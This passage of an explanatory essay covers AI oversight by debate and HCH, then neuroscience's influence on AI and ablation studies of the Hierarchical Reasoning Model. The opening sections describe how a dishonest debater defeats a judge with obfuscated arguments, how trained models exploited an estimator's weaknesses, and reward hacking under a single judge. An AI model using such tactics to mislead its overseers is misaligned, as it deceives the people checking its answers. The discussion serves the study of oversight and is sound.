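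Exactly one of the two primes lies below the number's square root, so the dishonest debater can keep cutting that range in two and claiming that neither part contains a factor. A judge who picks a part at random each time has about a one in a million chance of reaching the false claim after 20 cuts.

Barnes and Christiano think a judge could learn to distrust this argument, since factoring is obviously harder than the honest debater's proof. The physics arguments were more worrying because they looked like honest ones. Honest arguments also had many steps that all had to be right, and judges often needed to be at least 99% confident about a step to favour the honest side. The researchers could construct obfuscated arguments for every physics question they were studying. They did not systematically test whether other experts could find the flaws, so their result does not show how often the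 tactic would succeed.

It also weakened an earlier theoretical hope for debate. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei had proved that a judge with modest computing power could use debate to settle any problem in PSPACE, the problems a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, even if it needs an enormous number of steps. The proof assumed debaters with unlimited computing power. Barnes and Christiano concluded that when debaters' computing power is limited, people can trust an argument only if it is small enough for someone to find a single flaw in it, or robust enough that its conclusion is wrong only if it contains many flaws. They doubt that such arguments can justify many important decisions.

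HCH is vulnerable too, because one of its trees may contain questions that nobody in it can answer and still look just like a good tree until someone expands all of it. Catching 90% of ordinary mistakes gives little protection against mistakes that someone has chosen because nobody can find them.

### Models in place of people

AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, describes obfuscation as a strategy that takes little computation but leaves the honest debater with a much harder problem to solve. In 2025 Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed a new form of debate to prevent this. *When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) explains and tests their proposal. A prover divides a claim into subclaims, and an estimator gives the probability that each one is true. The prover then picks the subclaim whose estimate it judges least accurate, and the process repeats until a trusted judge can check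 what remains.

The estimator doesn't have to find the flaw. If it doesn't know which of two ranges contains a factor, it can give each claim a probability of 50%, and the prover gains nothing by picking either. In theory, dishonest provers lose on average if the estimator's probabilities are accurate, while honest provers gain if their arguments are stable. An argument is stable if small changes in the probabilities of its subclaims make little difference to its conclusion. Many long arguments in which every step matters are not stable, so the theory doesn't guarantee that an honest prover can win with them.

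Guan and Hou trained a one-billion-parameter language model for each role, using questions about long passages of text. Larger language models acted as the trusted judge. The method consistently failed to produce truthful reasoning. Instead, the models learned to exploit the estimator's weaknesses or settled into uninformative behaviour. Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between what the theory rewards and what training can find, and they argue that the models' small size isn't the whole explanation. An experiment with only small models is weak evidence for that argument, but it does show that engineers can't rely on a proof about ideal players to predict how trained ones will behave.

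Simpler forms of debate have done better. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reported the first increase in judges' accuracy from training models to debate, after earlier work had found no significant gain. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* compared two ways of training models on mathematics problems with known answers, both using a language model as the judge. When a single model was trained to maximize reward from the judge, its reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked early and then fell. Accuracy rose along with reward when two models were trained by debating each other.

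The judge still has to be good enough to follow the debate. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) used problems in code, logic and mathematics to compare debate with "consultancy", in which the judge hears from only one side. Debate helped only when the judge was above a certain level of ability. In one successful pair, Claude Opus 4.6 was the debater and the slightly weaker Opus 4.5 was the judge. Such results are encouraging for checking models that are slightly more capable than their judges, but people may eventually have to judge models that are far more capable than they are.

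### Tracing an answer back to a person

These structures are attractive because people could see where an answer came from. A talk on debate, *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, expresses the hope that every answer we rely on will trace back to a situation in which a human fully understood why it was correct. If HCH worked as intended, it could guarantee part of this. An auditor could trace Hugh's 2% back to the 100 sick people and the 4,995 healthy ones, and see which copy had supplied each number.

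She could trace the answer of 95% just as easily, back to Hugh's question and a correct subtraction, and she would find no false step. She would catch the mistake only if she realised that Hugh had forgotten the healthy people, so an auditor who thought like Hugh would approve the answer. The record guarantees only that the answer came from human judgements, not that those judgements were right or that anyone asked the right questions.

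An auditor can read a tree of 156 nodes in an afternoon, but would have to sample a tree of ten million, and obfuscated arguments can defeat sampling. If models stand in for Hugh, the record contains predictions of what a person would say, and someone has to check those against real people. Indirect normativity wouldn't produce even a record of predictions. If an AI reported that the idealised brain would approve of its plan, nobody could check the brain's reasoning, because the centuries of reflection would never have taken place.

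## Algorithms that AI and neuroscience share

HCH would use people's answers without copying how their brains produce them. The case for copying the method itself depends on premise 2, that an identifiable feature of the brain makes it reason well. The usual evidence that such features can be found is historical. In *NeuroAI and Beyond*, a report from a workshop at the US National Science Foundation, Zador, Fellous and colleagues (2026) write that the major leaps in AI "share a common origin: neuroscience". Their examples include McCulloch and Pitts's model of the neuron, the convolutional networks that recognise images, and the attention mechanism in transformers.

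A machine can come to resemble a brain in several ways. In inspiration, an engineer reads about a mechanism in the brain and copies it. In convergence, engineers independently reach a solution that evolution also reached. In explanation after the fact, researchers use an existing algorithm to interpret the brain. Only inspiration shows that studying brains helped anyone build the machine. Convergence suggests that the solution is a good one, because two separate searches found it. An explanation after the fact may be true, but people easily see a likeness when they already know what to look for.

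### From a cat's visual cortex to image recognition

Convolution is the clearest case of neuroscience inspiring an AI algorithm. Around 1960, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel recorded from single cells in the visual cortex of cats while showing them bars of light. Cells they called simple responded to a bar at one angle in one place. Cells they called complex also responded best to a particular angle, but kept responding when the bar moved a little. Hubel and Wiesel suggested that each complex cell collects signals from several simple cells that respond best to the same angle in neighbouring places.

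In 1980 the engineer Kunihiko Fukushima built this arrangement into a network called the neocognitron. It alternated layers of "S-cells", which detected a pattern at a particular place, with layers of "C-cells", which tolerated small shifts in the pattern's position. Yann LeCun and his colleagues at Bell Labs used a similar arrangement in 1989 to read handwritten digits from US mail, but trained the network with backpropagation.

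The detecting step works by sliding a small grid of weights, called a filter, over the image:

output(i, j) = Σ over a and b of w(a, b) × image(i + a, j + b)

Here i and j give the filter's position, and a and b run over the cells of its grid. For a row of pixels with brightness 0, 0, 0, 9, 9, 9 and a filter with weights −1 and +1, the outputs are 0, 0, 9, 0, 0. The 9 marks the edge between dark and light. If the edge moves one pixel to the right, the outputs become 0, 0, 0, 9, 0. The filter does the job of the simple cells. A second step, called pooling, does the job of a complex cell, for example by keeping only the larger of the third and fourth outputs, which is 9 in both cases.

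Using one filter everywhere also saves many weights. Connecting every pixel of a 100 × 100 image to each of 10,000 units would take 100 million weights, while a 5 × 5 filter has 25. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton trained a large convolutional network on 1.2 million labelled photographs and entered it in a competition. The right label was missing from its top five guesses for 15.3% of the test images, compared with 26.2% for the next best entry.

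Their network kept the local detectors, pooling and successive layers of Hubel and Wiesel's model. It had no spikes, no feedback connections while processing an image, and no sharp centre of gaze that it could move around. Sharing one filter across the image isn't biological either, because cells that respond to different parts of the scene have their own connections, and no known mechanism would keep those connections identical.

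An engineer could have arrived at convolution without experiments on the cat's visual cortex, since an object may appear anywhere in a photograph and a detector that is useful in one corner is probably useful in the others. Convolution is also not essential. In 2020 Alexey Dosovitskiy and colleagues cut images into small patches and fed them to a transformer as if they were words. The transformer did somewhat worse than comparable convolutional networks when trained on about 1.3 million images, but matched or beat them after training on 300 million. Convolution is an inductive bias that is most valuable when data are scarce, and research on the visual cortex suggested it decades before anyone had 300 million images to train on.

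### Learning from surprise

The case of dopamine ran largely in the other direction. In reinforcement learning, a machine learns from rewards which situations and actions are good. It has to work out how much credit to give to events that came long before the reward. Temporal-difference learning does this by comparing each prediction with the next one:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

new V(s) = V(s) + αδ

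V(s) is the total reward the learner expects from situation s onwards, s′ is the situation that follows, and r is any reward it gets on the way. The discount γ, between 0 and 1, makes distant rewards count for less, and α sets how fast the learner changes its estimates. The reward prediction error, δ, is positive when things turn out better than expected and negative when they turn out worse.

Suppose a monkey sees a light, then hears a tone, and then gets juice worth 1. Let γ be 1 and α be 0.5, and let the values of the light and the tone start at 0. On the first trial, the tone brings no error, because 0 + 0 − 0 = 0. The juice brings an error of 1 + 0 − 0 = 1, which raises the value of the tone to 0.5. On the second trial, the tone brings an error of 0 + 0.5 − 0 = 0.5, which raises the value of the light to 0.25. The error at the juice falls to 1 + 0 − 0.5 = 0.5. The light comes on at unpredictable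 times, so its arrival always brings an error equal to its current value.

| Trial | Error at the light | Error at the tone | Error at the juice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.125 |
| After many trials | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| After many trials, juice withheld | 1 | 0 | −1 |

In temporal-difference learning, the prediction error moves from the juice back to the earliest event that predicts it. Wolfram Schultz had seen much the same pattern in dopamine-releasing cells in the midbrains of monkeys. The cells fired a burst when juice came unexpectedly. Once the monkey had learned that a signal predicted juice, the burst came at the signal instead, and if the juice then failed to arrive, the cells fell almost silent when it was due. Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague described the match between this firing pattern and temporal-difference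 learning in 1997.

The algorithm was already well established by then. Richard Sutton had published a general account of it in 1988, and in the early 1990s Gerald Tesauro used it to train a backgammon program that played at close to the level of the best human players. So the dopamine recordings can't have inspired the algorithm. Schultz and his colleagues used it afterward to explain the recordings, and their explanation has since passed harder tests than fitting that original data. A rat that already expects sugar after a tone normally learns little about a light that comes on with the tone, because the sugar is no surprise. In 2013 Elizabeth Steinberg and colleagues stimulated rats' dopamine cells when the sugar arrived, and the rats did learn about the light.

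Engineers can also draw on studies of animal behavior. Sutton and his colleague Andrew Barto built on psychologists' theories of conditioning, especially a 1972 model by Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner in which animals learn only when something surprises them. In *Crossing the Cleft*, Chance, Aimone and colleagues (2020) describe reinforcement learning as closer to psychology and cognitive neuroscience than to the biology of neurons. Griffiths, in Next Big Idea Club's *What AI Can Teach You About Your Brain*, more broadly credits psychologists who wanted to understand the mind with key advances in artificial neural networks. Temporal-difference learning fits that description, since its inventors drew on animal behavior and researchers connected it to brain cells later.

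### Optimistic and pessimistic cells

Neuroscientists also borrowed a newer version of the algorithm from AI. Ordinary temporal-difference learning estimates an average, so it can't distinguish a guaranteed reward of 5 from an even chance of 0 or 10. In 2017 Marc Bellemare, Will Dabney and Rémi Munos had a program learn the whole distribution of possible future rewards, a method called distributional reinforcement learning, and it scored better on Atari games.

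One way to do it is to use many units that learn at different speeds from good and bad surprises. Take the even chance of 0 or 10, and a unit that learns three times as fast from positive errors as from negative ones. Its estimate V stops moving when the two pulls balance:

3 × (10 − V) = 1 × V, so V = 7.5

A unit with the opposite bias settles at 2.5, and an unbiased unit at 5. A reward of 6 therefore produces a negative error in the optimistic unit and a positive error in the other two. Together, the units' values reflect how spread out the rewards are.

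Dabney and colleagues (2020) looked for this pattern in recordings of dopamine cells from mice that received seven different sizes of reward at random. The reward size at which a cell's response switched from a dip to a burst differed from cell to cell, whereas it should have been the same for all of them if they used the same average. Cells with a higher switching point also responded more steeply to good surprises than to bad ones, as the theory requires. From the recordings, the researchers could roughly reconstruct which rewards the mice had been getting. In 2025 Adam Lowet and colleagues found further support in the striatum, a region that receives much of the brain's dopamine. One type of cell there mostly represented the upper end of the range of rewards, and another type mostly represented the lower end.

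Neuroscientists still disagree about what dopamine does. Huijeong Jeong and colleagues argued in 2022 that mice learn by looking backwards from a reward to what tends to come before it, and that dopamine marks events whose causes are worth learning about. They reported several experimental results that they thought temporal-difference learning could not explain. Lechen Qian and colleagues replied in 2025 with experiments in which mice got extra rewards between trials. They found that a temporal-difference model predicted both the mice's behaviour and their dopamine responses, while the backward-looking model did not. But the temporal-difference model needed the right way of dividing the time between trials into situations, and choosing that division gives modellers some of the freedom that Bowers and Davis criticised in Bayesian models.

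Other dopamine signals may have little to do with reward. Francesca Greenstreet and colleagues reported in 2025 that dopamine at the far end of the striatum tracks how unusual an action is in the circumstances, which would help an animal form habits. The backgammon program would play just as well whatever dopamine does in the brain.

### Grid cells, with and without help

Convergence would be more useful to an engineer than either story, because it would identify a solution that works for both brains and machines. The best-known claim of this kind concerns grid cells. In 2005 Edvard and May-Britt Moser's laboratory in Norway found cells in the rat's entorhinal cortex, near the hippocampus, that fire when the rat is at any of many points across the floor. These points form a regular lattice of triangles. Place cells, by contrast, usually fire in just one area of a small room.

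Andrea Banino and colleagues (2018), mostly at DeepMind, trained a network to track a simulated rat's position from its speed and turning, a task called path integration. The network's target outputs were the activities of simulated place cells and of cells that indicate which way the head is facing, rather than coordinates. A middle layer had 512 units, and training switched off a random half of them at each step. After training, 129 of the 512 units, or about 25%, had lattice-like patterns of activity. These patterns depended on the random switching, and the targets contained no lattices.

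The researchers then built the network into an agent that had to find goals in virtual mazes. The agent did better than agents without the grid-like network, and it took shortcuts when new doors opened. Silencing the most grid-like units harmed its performance more than silencing other units, which is some evidence that the lattices helped it navigate. Many readers concluded that brains have grid cells because any good navigator would develop them.

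Rylan Schaeffer, Mikail Khona and Ila Fiete (2022) tested that conclusion by training more than 11,000 networks on path integration with different architectures, settings and targets. Nearly 90% learned the task, but only about 10% of those developed grid-like units, even counting networks with just one. (This is a share of networks, so it can't be compared directly with Banino's 25% of units.)

Whether lattices appeared in these experiments depended mostly on what the networks were trained to output. Networks trained to output either coordinates or the activity of place cells with a plain bump almost never developed them. Lattices appeared when each simulated place cell had a ring of inhibition around its bump, a shape called a Mexican hat, and the bump had a suitable width. They tended to disappear when the place cells varied in width and shape, as real ones do. The width the researchers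 chose also determined the spacing of the lattice, so the spacing cannot count as a prediction of the networks.

Ben Sorscher and colleagues replied that their 2019 mathematical theory of these networks already explained when lattices do and don't appear. Mexican-hat targets favour patterns that repeat at one distance. Three sets of waves with that spacing form a triangular lattice when they cross at 60 degrees. A rule that activity can't be negative favours this lattice over stripes or squares. On this account, many of the 11,000 networks failed because their settings did not meet known conditions.

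Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that this conceded their point, because if a lattice needs a particular target unrelated to path integration, path integration doesn't produce it. They also argued that the theory matches trained networks only loosely. The two sides largely agree about which designs produce lattices but disagree about whether those designs are a natural way to pose the problem. Nobody has shown that real place cells have the required shape, so Schaeffer's side has the stronger argument, and the networks don't show that navigation by itself leads to grid cells.

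Grid cells may still be a good solution to a richer problem. In other work from 2023, Schaeffer, Khona, Fiete and others dropped the place-cell targets and trained a network to give different positions different codes, to give the same position the same code whatever route it took there, and to pack many positions into few units. The network developed lattices with several different spacings, as rats have. The designers chose these requirements too, but at least they describe what a navigator might need rather than how place cells behave.

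### Attention and next-word prediction

The disagreement about recent AI is mostly about transformers. Zador and colleagues trace attention to "the cortical principle that processing resources must be allocated selectively to relevant inputs", while König and Negrello think biology played at most a peripheral role in the design. The resemblance is loose, because an animal attends to one thing when it can't process everything, but standard self-attention compares every token with every other, which takes up to a million scores for a text of 1,000 tokens. It gives some tokens more weight but still has to examine the rest. Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio introduced attention for translation in 2014, so that a network could search the original sentence for the words relevant to the next word of the translation. They may have had human attention in mind, but the engineering problem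 explains the design well enough.

The training goal of language models also has a counterpart in neuroscience. Rao, Sathish and colleagues write in *Lessons from Neuroscience for AI* (2025) that AI researchers "independently discovered" the value of predicting the next token while neuroscientists were looking for prediction errors in the brain. That would be convergence, though only at Marr's computational level. In predictive coding, a form of predictive processing, the brain uses its errors to revise its current view of the world as well as to learn. A language model uses the error in its predicted token only during training, not while answering a question. Zador and colleagues also call the direct evidence for predictive coding in the brain contested.

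An opposing essay in The Transmitter, *The brain holds no exclusive rights on how to create intelligence*, describes transformers as surprisingly powerful and surprisingly unlike brains, since they have no internal dynamics and cannot tell time. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues, 2026), an earlier report from the same workshop, notes that animals learn over seconds, hours and years, whereas a large language model has one long period of training and then answers questions without changing its weights.

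### Counting what crossed over

Citations allow a broader check on these histories than a few famous examples do. Renato Duarte, a neuroscientist at the University of Coimbra, analysed them in The Transmitter's *Examining the bridge between neuroscience and AI* (2026). He found that the connection between the fields is real and growing, but narrow. Most of what neuroscience takes from AI is tools, and much of what AI takes from neuroscience is classical concepts. Duarte concludes that AI's recent achievements owe neuroscience "surprisingly little in their actual machinery and operating principles".

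The Transmitter's *Machine learning* page summarizes two commentaries on his analysis. One reasonably warns that citations may underestimate neuroscience's influence on AI, and suggests following the people who carried ideas between the fields. For example, an engineer who uses convolution today may cite a recent network and never mention Hubel and Wiesel, although the idea came from them. Citations can also exaggerate the influence, since a paper may mention the brain in its introduction without drawing on neuroscience.

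The other commentary argues that the rising number of brain-inspired AI papers is a substantial footprint, and that many current design choices parallel supposed properties of the brain. But the number of such papers can rise while their share of all AI papers falls, as it would if they went from 100 of 1,000 (10%) to 500 of 50,000 (1%). The parallels might also be due to convergence or hindsight rather than inspiration. Bavaresco (2026), in *Are Recent Generative AI Models ‘Thinking’ Thanks to ‘Brain-Inspired’ Design Choices?*, adds that "brain-inspired" often leaves unclear how much is fact and how much is metaphor, or even which part of the brain is meant. Copying the hippocampus, which helps with memory, is very different from copying the primary visual cortex.

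Not everyone who knows both fields well thinks the exchange between them is over. David Sussillo, a computational neuroscientist who has spent almost two decades at Google Brain and Meta Reality Labs, co-wrote *Toward Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence* (Zador, Richards and colleagues, 2022), which called neuroscience an important driver of progress in AI and called for more investment in it. The introduction to The Transmitter's interview with him about how the fields have diverged, *Neuroscience gave AI its start. What happens now?* (2026), suggests that AI may help neuroscience in the short term, while neuroscience may still contribute to AI in the long term.

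Zador and colleagues make a similar bet. They argue that current AI handles the physical world badly, stops learning after training, and wastes energy and data, and that larger transformers are unlikely to fix this. They may be right that AI needs new ideas, and convolution shows that the brain can supply one. But new ideas could also come from psychology, as temporal-difference learning did, or from engineers working on a problem such as translation. Wherever a component came from, engineers have to remove it and measure how much worse the system performs to find out whether it is useful.

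## Whether the brain-inspired part does the work in the Hierarchical Reasoning Model

Several groups have run this kind of experiment on the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), which the Singapore company Sapient Intelligence released in June 2025. In *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) call the human brain a "compelling blueprint" for reasoning in many steps. HRM has only 27 million weights, but they reported that it beat far larger language models on some hard puzzles. If the slow and fast processing they borrowed from the brain explains that result, HRM is good evidence for premise 2.

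### Slow and fast modules

A transformer sends its input through a fixed number of layers, so it can carry out only a fixed number of steps in a row before producing an output. Language models can take more steps by writing out their intermediate work as text. Wang and colleagues wanted a network, the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), that repeats its calculations internally instead, and they cite three principles from neuroscience. Higher areas of the cortex handle more abstract information, over longer periods, than lower areas do. Different levels work at different speeds, with rhythms from 4–8 to 30–100 cycles a second. Feedback connections let the brain refine its first interpretations. Wang and colleagues add that HRM's modules do not correspond to particular brain rhythms.

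HRM has two modules, each a four-layer transformer. Each module has a state, which is a set of numbers that it keeps updating:

z_L ← f_L(z_L, z_H, x)

z_H ← f_H(z_H, z_L)

Here x is the puzzle, z_L is the state of the fast, "low-level" module, and z_H is the state of the slow, "high-level" module. f_L and f_H are the functions the two modules compute. The fast module updates twice, and then the slow module updates once. HRM runs this cycle twice, and then an output layer computes an answer from z_H.

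When a network repeats the same calculation, its state often settles quickly, and further repetition then achieves nothing. HRM's two speeds are meant to solve this problem. Each change in the slow state gives the fast module a new problem to work on, so the calculation keeps going for longer.

An outer loop repeats this process. After each pass, HRM has a complete draft answer and can stop or start another pass from its current states, up to a maximum of 16 passes. During training, a program compares every draft with the correct answer and adjusts the weights each time, which Wang and colleagues call deep supervision. HRM also learns when to stop by estimating the value of stopping and of continuing, where stopping earns 1 if the draft is right and 0 if it is wrong. Wang and colleagues liken this to people switching between quick, automatic thinking and slow deliberation. Jolicoeur-Martineau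 (2025), in *Less is More*, notes that learned stopping only saves time in training, because HRM always uses all 16 passes in tests. Those 16 passes include 96 module updates of four layers each, which give this small network an effective depth of 384 layers.

### The comparison with mouse cortex

Wang and colleagues also looked for a likeness between the trained network and a real brain. They used the participation ratio, which measures how many independent directions a group of cells or units varies in:

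PR = (Σ λᵢ)² / Σ λᵢ²

Each λ is the amount of variation along one direction. If activity varies equally along three directions, PR is 3²/3 = 3. If the amounts are 10, 0.1 and 0.1, PR is only 1.04, because nearly all the variation is along one direction.

While HRM solved 100 Sudokus, the participation ratio was about 90 in its slow module and about 30 in its fast module, a 2.98-fold difference. In the mouse cortex, the participation ratio is also about 2.25 times as high in areas that combine information as in areas that receive it from the senses. In an untrained copy of HRM, the two modules had values of 41 and 42, so the difference in the trained model came from training and not just the wiring.

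Wang and colleagues describe 2.98 as closely matching 2.25, although it is about a third larger. The resemblance also may not reflect a shared principle. HRM reads its answers from the slow state, which may vary in many ways simply because the answers to 100 different Sudokus do. In any case, a resemblance to mice can't show that two modules solve Sudokus better than one. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence is correlational and leave the question of cause to future work.

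### What an ARC puzzle asks for

HRM became famous for its score on ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles that the organisation ARC Prize uses to test AI systems. Each puzzle shows two or three pairs of coloured grids. The same rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. For example, the first grids might contain hollow green shapes, and the second grids the same shapes filled in with yellow. The solver gets two attempts to get every cell right.

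ARC-AGI-1 was released in 2019, and the harder ARC-AGI-2 in 2025. Both have a public evaluation set, which researchers use to test their own systems, and a hidden set, which ARC Prize uses to check the researchers' claimed results.

HRM receives these puzzles one grid at a time, whereas a person would look at all the examples together. Each grid comes with an identification number for its puzzle, and HRM has to learn during training which rule goes with which number. It therefore can't attempt a new puzzle until engineers have trained it on that puzzle's examples, though they withhold the answer to the test grid. They also create up to 1,000 altered copies of each puzzle by rotating, flipping or recolouring the grids. HRM answers every copy, and a program reverses the alterations and submits the two most common answers.

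### Taking out the two modules

Wang and colleagues claimed a score of about 41% on the public ARC-AGI-1 set (one version of their paper gives 40.3%). ARC Prize then ran HRM on the hidden sets, where it scored 32% on ARC-AGI-1 and 2% on ARC-AGI-2. ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* calls the first score impressive for such a small model but does not count the second as meaningful progress. The fall from 41% to 32% doesn't mean that HRM had merely memorised the public puzzles. If it had, ARC Prize would have expected a score of 10% or less. ARC Prize had also never matched the two sets for difficulty, and with only 100 hidden puzzles, luck alone could move the score by about 9 points either way.

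Wang and colleagues compared HRM with an ordinary transformer of the same size, which scored 21% on the public set. But that transformer answered in a single pass and lacked both the two modules and the outer loop, so the comparison couldn't show which of them raised HRM's score.

ARC Prize separated the two. Its researchers replaced the slow and fast modules with a transformer of the same size and kept everything else, including the loop. Without any tuning, the transformer came within about 5 points of HRM. When both networks were limited to one pass, they did about equally well. Jolicoeur-Martineau quotes more exact figures from this analysis, which make it possible to fill in all four combinations:

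| Score on the public ARC-AGI-1 set | One pass | Repeated passes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | About 19% | 35.7% |
| Slow and fast modules | 19% | 39.0% |

Repeating the passes adds 17 to 20 points, 13 of them from the first repetition. The slow and fast modules add about 3 points, and only when the passes are repeated.

Some or all of those 3 points may come from HRM's extra computation rather than its hierarchy. In each pass, HRM runs six updates of four layers, or 24 layers in all, while a transformer with the same number of weights runs 8. The learned stopping rule, the other feature with a psychological justification, improved the score by only a few points over always using 16 passes in training.

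The loop matters mostly during training. ARC Prize trained one version of HRM with up to 16 passes and then allowed it only one pass in the test. It still scored over 15 points more than a version trained with one pass. So extra computation on each puzzle, the usual explanation for HRM's performance, is at best half the explanation. Much of the benefit comes from training the model to refine its answers, and remains when it gets only one pass in the test.

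ARC Prize also questioned how much HRM learns about puzzles in general. Wang and colleagues had trained it on the examples from 960 puzzles, including the 400 in the test. When ARC Prize trained it on the examples from those 400 alone, it still scored 31%. Most of HRM's ability therefore comes from fitting its weights to the puzzles it will be tested on. We would not call a person a good reasoner if they had to study a puzzle's examples for hours and learned little from them about other puzzles.

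### A smaller network without the biology

Jolicoeur-Martineau, a researcher at Samsung's AI laboratory in Montreal, thought the biological arguments made it hard to see why HRM worked, especially since Wang and colleagues had published no table showing what happened when they removed each part. In her simpler interpretation, the slow state is just the current answer, and the fast state is a set of working notes. The network computes improved notes from the puzzle, the current answer and the old notes, then uses the new notes to improve the answer.

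On this interpretation, the model doesn't need a hierarchy, or even two networks. Her Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) uses one two-layer network to update both the notes and the answer. The network updates the notes if the puzzle is among its inputs, and the answer if it isn't. In each round, the network updates the notes six times and the answer once.

She tested TRM on ARC and on Sudoku-Extreme, a collection of Sudokus so hard that a good solving program has to guess and backtrack an average of 22 times per puzzle. The Sudoku training set has only 1,000 puzzles, plus altered copies of them. One version of TRM uses self-attention and the other replaces it with a simpler layer.

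| Network | Weights | ARC-AGI-1 (public) | ARC-AGI-2 (public) | Sudoku-Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer, one pass | 27 million | 21.0% | 0% | 0% |
| HRM | 27 million | 40.3% | 5.0% | 55.0% |
| TRM with attention | 7 million | 44.6% | 7.8% | 74.7% |
| TRM without attention | 5 million (Sudoku), 19 million (ARC) | 29.6% | 2.4% | 87.4% |

The version with attention beat HRM on all three tests using about a quarter as many weights. The version without attention did best on Sudoku but much worse on ARC, so no single network produced all the best scores.

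Jolicoeur-Martineau then put some of HRM's features back into her best Sudoku network. Using separate networks for the notes and the answer reduced its accuracy from 87.4% to 82.4%. The comparison is a little unfair to HRM because two networks have twice as many weights as one, and a larger network overfits more easily when trained on only 1,000 puzzles. In *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models*, Shakhvalieva, Kharchev and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison with equal numbers of weights and found no general advantage for either design. A single shared module did better on mazes and ARC-AGI-1, separate modules did slightly better on Sudoku and on a task of predicting patterns of cells, and the two were nearly level on arithmetic.

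### The shortcut that was supposed to be more like the brain

Restoring HRM's training method caused the largest drop in performance on Sudoku. In a network that repeats its computation, backpropagation normally works back through every repetition, so the computer has to store every intermediate state. Wang and colleagues considered it unlikely that the brain does this. HRM traces errors only through each module's last update and treats all earlier states as fixed. This saves memory, and they describe it as more biologically plausible.

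They justify the shortcut by assuming that the network's state has settled. Suppose a state z consists of a single number, and each update replaces it with a × z + w, where w is a weight and a is a fixed number between 0 and 1. The state settles when z = a × z + w, which gives:

z = w / (1 − a)

If a is 0.5, z settles at 2w, so raising w raises z by twice as much. The shortcut treats the old z as fixed, so it estimates that z rises only as much as w. This estimate is half the right size but in the right direction, so training can still work. If a is 0.9, the estimate is a tenth of the right size. With thousands of numbers that affect one another, the direction can also be wrong.

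Jolicoeur-Martineau points out that HRM makes only four updates before it applies the shortcut, and that its states are still changing at that point. When she put the shortcut into TRM, TRM's accuracy on Sudoku fell from 87.4% to 56.5%, close to HRM's 55%. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Reasoning Model*, found something similar on ARC-AGI-1 with a network that repeats its layers eight times. It scored 22.5% when they traced errors through only the last repetition, about 39% through the last six, and 36% through all eight. Tracing errors only part of the way back seems to work best, at least in their experiments and those of Shakhvalieva and colleagues.

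These results count against the shortcut but show little about the brain, which may assign credit in a much better way. They do show that biological plausibility is not a reason to expect a method to work better in a machine, which can easily store a few more states.

### Looking inside the network

Wang and colleagues describe HRM's slow module as an abstract planner and its fast module as handling details. Rodrigues and Kang (2026) tested this in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* by altering each module's state while HRM was solving a puzzle. In Sudoku, the slow state held the developing solution. Replacing it with the slow state from another puzzle moved the output toward that puzzle's numbers, whereas freezing the fast state after the first pass made almost no difference.

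In mazes, the roles were closer to the reverse. From the fifth pass onwards, replacing the fast state with one from a different maze reduced the share of valid paths by 43 to 56 percentage points. Replacing the slow state had little effect until the last pass. The modules therefore have no fixed division of labour between planning and detail. Rodrigues and Kang suggest that the two separate states are mainly useful to researchers, who can alter one at a time to learn how the network works.

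Ren and Liu (2026), in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, found that HRM could solve extremely hard Sudokus but sometimes failed when given a finished grid with one number missing. On very easy puzzles, it often reached the right answer and then changed it, keeping its answer stable only about 75% of the time. The training puzzles were all hard, so HRM had not been trained to leave a nearly finished grid alone.

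Ren and Liu also tracked HRM's errors from one pass to the next. On a single puzzle, the errors usually stay about the same for many passes, then either drop suddenly to zero or never do. Averaged over many puzzles, they fall smoothly, which makes it look as if HRM gradually refines its answer. Ren and Liu conclude that HRM is closer to guessing than to reasoning. "Guessing" may be too strong, since people also get stuck on a problem and then suddenly see the answer. But HRM can fail to fill in a single missing number in a Sudoku, which nobody who understood the rules would do.

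If HRM is guessing, it should do better with more guesses. Ren and Liu added easier puzzles to the training data, gave HRM several equivalent versions of each test puzzle, and combined the answers from several saved copies of the network. Its accuracy rose from 54.5% to 96.9%. None of these changes makes HRM more like a brain, and using several puzzle versions and network copies requires more computation.

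### The case for recurrence

A defender of HRM can fairly reply that these experiments removed the wrong feature. Recurrent connections were one of the three principles that Wang and colleagues took from neuroscience, and recurrence, the repeated use of the same network on its own results, clearly matters. Rodrigues and Kang trained four rivals to HRM on hard Sudokus. A transformer that updated a single state 16 times solved 51.4% of the test puzzles, slightly more than HRM, while a similar transformer that made one pass solved less than 1%. The 51.4% somewhat overstates the first transformer's performance, because it comes from the best of several saved versions and the score fell to about 25% with more training, but even 25% is far above the one-pass score.

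Gao and colleagues made the fairest comparison. They looped a four-layer network eight times and compared it with two ordinary transformers, one with the same number of weights and one that used the same amount of computation.

| Network | Relative number of weights | Relative computation | ARC-AGI-1, first attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 layers, used once | 4 | 4 | 5.1% |
| 32 layers, used once | 32 | 32 | 23.8% |
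| 4 layers, used 8 times | 4 | 32 | 40.0% |

The recurrent network does better in both comparisons, so extra computation alone doesn't explain its advantage. The full model, the Universal Reasoning Model, scored 53.8% on ARC-AGI-1 and 16.0% on ARC-AGI-2. Part of the improvement came from a short convolution, an operation distantly related to the image filters that engineers based on the cat's visual cortex. Removing it lowered the ARC-AGI-1 score by 8.5 points.

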